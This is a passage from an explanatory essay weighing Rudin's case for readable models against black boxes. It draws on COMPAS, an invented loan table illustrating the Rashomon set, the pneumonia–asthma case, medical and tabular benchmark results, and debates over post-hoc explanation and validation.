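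However, COMPAS is secret rather than complex, and its owner did not build it by machine learning. The comparison therefore shows that courts don't need a secret model, not that accurate prediction doesn't need a complex one. A 2018 FICO contest is better evidence. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable additive model, which won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data.

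Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

The second step is sound for surrogates such as those LIME produces. A surrogate that agrees with a model 90% of the time misrepresents the model in one case in ten. Even when their outputs agree, the two may use different inputs. In Rudin's example, the formula that the news organization ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores used race, but COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

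But some explanations don't imitate the whole model. For example, a solver can prove that a particular set of boosted trees will refuse any applicant with a given income and number of missed payments. This explanation is exactly right, but it can't replace the trees because it covers only applicants with those values. The second step therefore fails for explanations that a solver has verified, whether they give sufficient reasons for a prediction or the smallest change that would alter it. Solvers are too slow for the largest networks, so people mostly have to use approximations there, and Rudin's objection still applies.

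### The Rashomon set

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses one of Breiman's own observations to argue against the claim that accuracy requires complexity. Breiman noticed that many different models often predict about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same events. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best model's.

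Suppose the invented bank has records of 800 loans, with 100 borrowers in each of eight groups:

| Has a job | Owns a home | Has a guarantor | Repaid, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 48 |
| Yes | No | No | 52 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 52 |
| No | Yes | No | 48 |
| No | No | Yes | 10 |
| No | No | No | 10 |

The most accurate function on these records predicts the majority outcome in each group and makes 232 errors, or 29%. It is awkward to explain, because a guarantor counts against people who have a job but no home and in favor of people who have a home but no job. The rules "grant a loan to anyone with a job" and "grant a loan to anyone who owns a home" each make 240 errors, or 30%.

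Four of the groups are almost evenly split, so changing the prediction for any one of them adds only four errors. Of the 256 possible functions, 16 are therefore within two percentage points of the best, and two of those depend on the answer to a single question. If every group had repaid either 90 or 10 loans out of 100, changing any prediction would add 80 errors, and only one function would be within that margin. If that function were complicated, the bank would have to choose between accuracy and readability.

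Rudin argues that when the data leave a lot of uncertainty, many functions with different predictions are almost equally accurate. If this collection, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it is likely to include a simple function. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because a large Rashomon set could contain only complicated functions.

Finding a readable model can also take a lot of computation. The program that found the three rules for Florida minimizes the error plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in the worst case but took under a minute on those data. Billa et al. benchmarked readable methods and found that those that explicitly look for small models took much longer to train.

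Breiman drew a different lesson from the same effect. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 inputs for a linear formula, and many of the resulting formulas may fit almost equally well while using different inputs, so each gives a different account of what matters. The bank has the same problem, since one of its simple rules would refuse an applicant with a home but no job and the other would accept them. Whichever rule the bank used would accurately explain its decision to the applicant, but would not show that jobs matter more than homes.

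### Asthma and pneumonia

A readable model can reveal things that an accuracy test does not, as one medical case shows. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with one reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

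The project also tried a method that learned readable rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

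The network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the network contained, so they chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 of the patients to train an additive model with 46 curves for single inputs and ten charts for pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a conference of the science association AAAS, Caruana writes that the old network had probably also learned misleading patterns about chest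 pain and heart disease.

Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients there had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted a low risk for them would have scored well. Correcting the model could make it safer but lower its measured accuracy.

Someone with query access to the network could also have found the error by asking for predictions about the same patients with and without asthma, much as the script in the stroke-trial audit found every reversed risk factor. But this method only finds patterns a tester thinks to check, and the readable model's graphs showed things that few testers would have looked for. For example, the curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently recorded all normal heart rates as zero.

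Readers still need medical knowledge to recognize a dangerous pattern. The graph for asthma looked wrong only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

### Medical models with almost equal accuracy

The additive model was as accurate as its opaque competitors. The table below gives AUCs from Caruana and colleagues for pneumonia and for predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. It also includes the unaltered models that Liu and Yang trained for their audit. They report a C statistic, which is the same as the AUC when the outcome is yes or no.

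| Model | Pneumonia: death | Return within 30 days | Stroke: death | Stroke: death or dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Additive model with some pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Neural network | – | – | 0.789 | 0.791 |

For stroke, the gap between the best and worst models is at most 0.005. Given 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the neural network would rank about 789 correctly and logistic regression about 794. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and they give no sign that the black boxes found anything the readable models missed. However, Liu and Yang helped the logistic regression by adding two interactions and curves for three inputs, which they chose in advance.

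Simple models compare less favorably at predicting hospital readmission. Plain logistic regression was 0.031 behind boosted trees, and the additive model closed almost all of that gap. But the data had 3,956 inputs, and the additive model had 4,456 terms. A doctor can read the few terms that contributed most to one patient's risk, as Caruana and colleagues suggest, but nobody is likely to check all the graphs for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

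### Larger benchmarks of tabular data

Medical studies like these cover few datasets and are run by researchers who often favor readable models. Readable models compare less favorably in large benchmarks. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks, and compared 16 types of model on them. One was the explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model with terms for pairs of features, trained by boosting.

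TabArena rates models using the Elo system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. By 2025 the best neural networks had caught up with boosted trees, and pretrained networks such as TabPFN led on small datasets. Developers train a pretrained network once, on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. To make a prediction about a new loan applicant, the network takes the applicant's data and the bank's entire table of past loans as input, without changing its parameters.

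The full ranking in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that pretrained networks held the first 19 places by October 31, 2026. The leader had a rating of 1,957 and the best boosted trees had 1,410, which implies that the leader would beat them on about 96% of datasets. The explainable boosting machine was not among the top 39 entries, so it was at least 70 points behind the best boosted trees. In a slightly later ranking in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), an updated pretrained network had raised the top rating to about 1,998.

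Cheng and colleagues also report results for BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets. It includes linear models but no other additive ones. The table shows the best-rated version of each type of model listed. The error columns show the average percentage by which the best entry's error was lower than the model's.

| Model | Elo, 98 yes-or-no and category tasks | Possible reduction in error | Elo, 44 tasks with numerical outcomes | Possible reduction in error |
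|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,377 | 13% | 1,383 | 6% |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 1,169 | 21% | 1,182 | 9% |
| Random forest | 962 | 28% | 924 | 14% |
| Linear model | 949 | 31% | 793 | 24% |

Linear models would beat TabPFN-3.5 on only about 8% of the yes-or-no and category tasks, but they would beat random forests, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, on about 48%. A black box is not necessarily accurate, and someone who uses a forest for such a task may be giving up readability for very little extra accuracy.

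Elo ratings show how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that always won by a tiny margin would have a very high rating. The error columns are more informative, but they show only relative differences. For a yes-or-no task, a 20% reduction in error could mean an improvement in AUC from 0.80 to 0.84, which a lender would notice, or from 0.990 to 0.992. *TabTune* (2025) estimates that the classification accuracy of pretrained networks is typically 2 to 4 percentage points higher than that of boosted trees.

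Rudin's objection to fixed datasets applies to these benchmarks because nobody read the linear models, corrected the data and tried again, and no specialist in each field chose the interactions, the way Liu and Yang did for stroke. On these benchmarks, a readable model trained automatically usually loses some accuracy, and by late 2026 the loss relative to the best black boxes was larger than when Rudin first called the trade-off a myth. The benchmarks don't measure how much of that loss careful work could recover.

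Developers also can't tell in advance which readable model to try. Across 216 datasets, Billa et al. found that explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting numerical outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, no readable method consistently did best.

### Images and language

Rudin limits the claim of equal accuracy to tables of meaningful inputs and accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, because whether a dark pixel is evidence for a 7 depends on the pixels around it. A model that adds up a separate effect for each pixel therefore loses most of the useful information. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly argues that decision trees are at a disadvantage when datasets are very large and the inputs are poorly defined, because each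 question in a tree concerns only one input.

Noise may also matter. Two applicants with identical records may have different outcomes, but people nearly always agree on which digit an image shows. The image data therefore leave few near-ties, as in the second version of the bank's records, and a simple function that gets many images wrong loses accuracy.

Rudin's answer for images is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs, and these comparisons are part of the calculation. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. However, a deep network still computes the resemblance, so a reader learns which past cases affected the prediction but not why the model rates them as similar, as with a support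 vector machine.

The accuracy gap between readable models and black boxes is even wider for language. A linear model that counts words can sort messages by topic, and people can read its coefficients. But no readable model can translate a page or answer an unfamiliar question nearly as well as a large language model.

### Explanations that help without being exact

If a task does require a black box, the second step of Rudin's argument becomes more important. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that explanations of black boxes are approximations but denies that this makes them useless. Doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment, and other people rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false.

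Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists used a black box to help them look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model also highlighted the areas that had influenced its output. With the highlights, they were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment they cite, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

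Other results in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. Some explanation methods produce reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. In one study, explanations with no real content increased people's trust about as much as genuine ones. In other studies, explanations made people rely too much on a model or perform worse with it. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations have similar faults, and that designers can reduce the risk, for example by making doctors record their own judgment first.

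The evidence supports testing each kind of explanation with the people who will use it. It doesn't support the view that inexact explanations are always harmful or that any explanation is better than none. Unlike most refused loan applicants, the radiologists could also check the explanation by comparing the highlighted area with the X-ray.

### Validation in place of explanation

Some philosophers think the demand for explanation is a mistake. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that worked for reasons nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have also used harmful treatments because the theories behind them seemed plausible. On this view, it is more important for a hospital to ask for careful evidence that a model is accurate than for an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite a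 related argument by Durán and Jongsma that information about a model's reliability can help justify a doctor in accepting its output.

The argument is strong when a model is tested under conditions like those in which it will be used. Regulators approve a drug after trials on patients who receive it, and they could require similar trials of a model. But most tests of machine learning models use old records, and the pneumonia network would have passed such a test. Rudin describes another network, which read chest X-rays and had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Its accuracy could fall at a hospital with different equipment.

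People also need to know more than a model's overall accuracy to decide when to overrule it. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who knew only that the score was right about two times in three might assume it already included the seriousness of the charge and so not consider it separately. If the model were a short list of rules, the judge could see that this factor was missing.

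### What each position would need to show

Rudin proposes that companies selling black boxes for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. To show that a task needs a black box, a company would have to compare the black box with the best readable model that a determined search could find, not with a plain logistic regression. It would also have to show that the difference in accuracy matters in practice, for instance by counting how many more defaults a bank would suffer if it used the readable model.

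Rudin's position requires someone to find a readable model for each task, since the argument from the Rashomon set establishes only that one probably exists. The people affected must also be able to read it, which is doubtful for a model with 4,456 terms. Researchers should also test whether reading a model leads people to catch its errors. The pneumonia project is a persuasive example, but its readers were experts who had spent years on the problem.

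To support their case, defenders of inexact explanations would need trials comparing doctors who use a black box alone, doctors who use one with explanations and doctors who use a readable model. The X-ray study compared only the first two groups, and for X-rays there may be no readable model accurate enough to include.

To rely on validation, people need to test the model under the conditions in which a hospital or bank will use it, including any changes its use causes. For the pneumonia network, that would have meant following patients sent home based on its predictions. Such a trial could have killed patients with asthma, so the researchers needed a way to find dangerous patterns before starting one.
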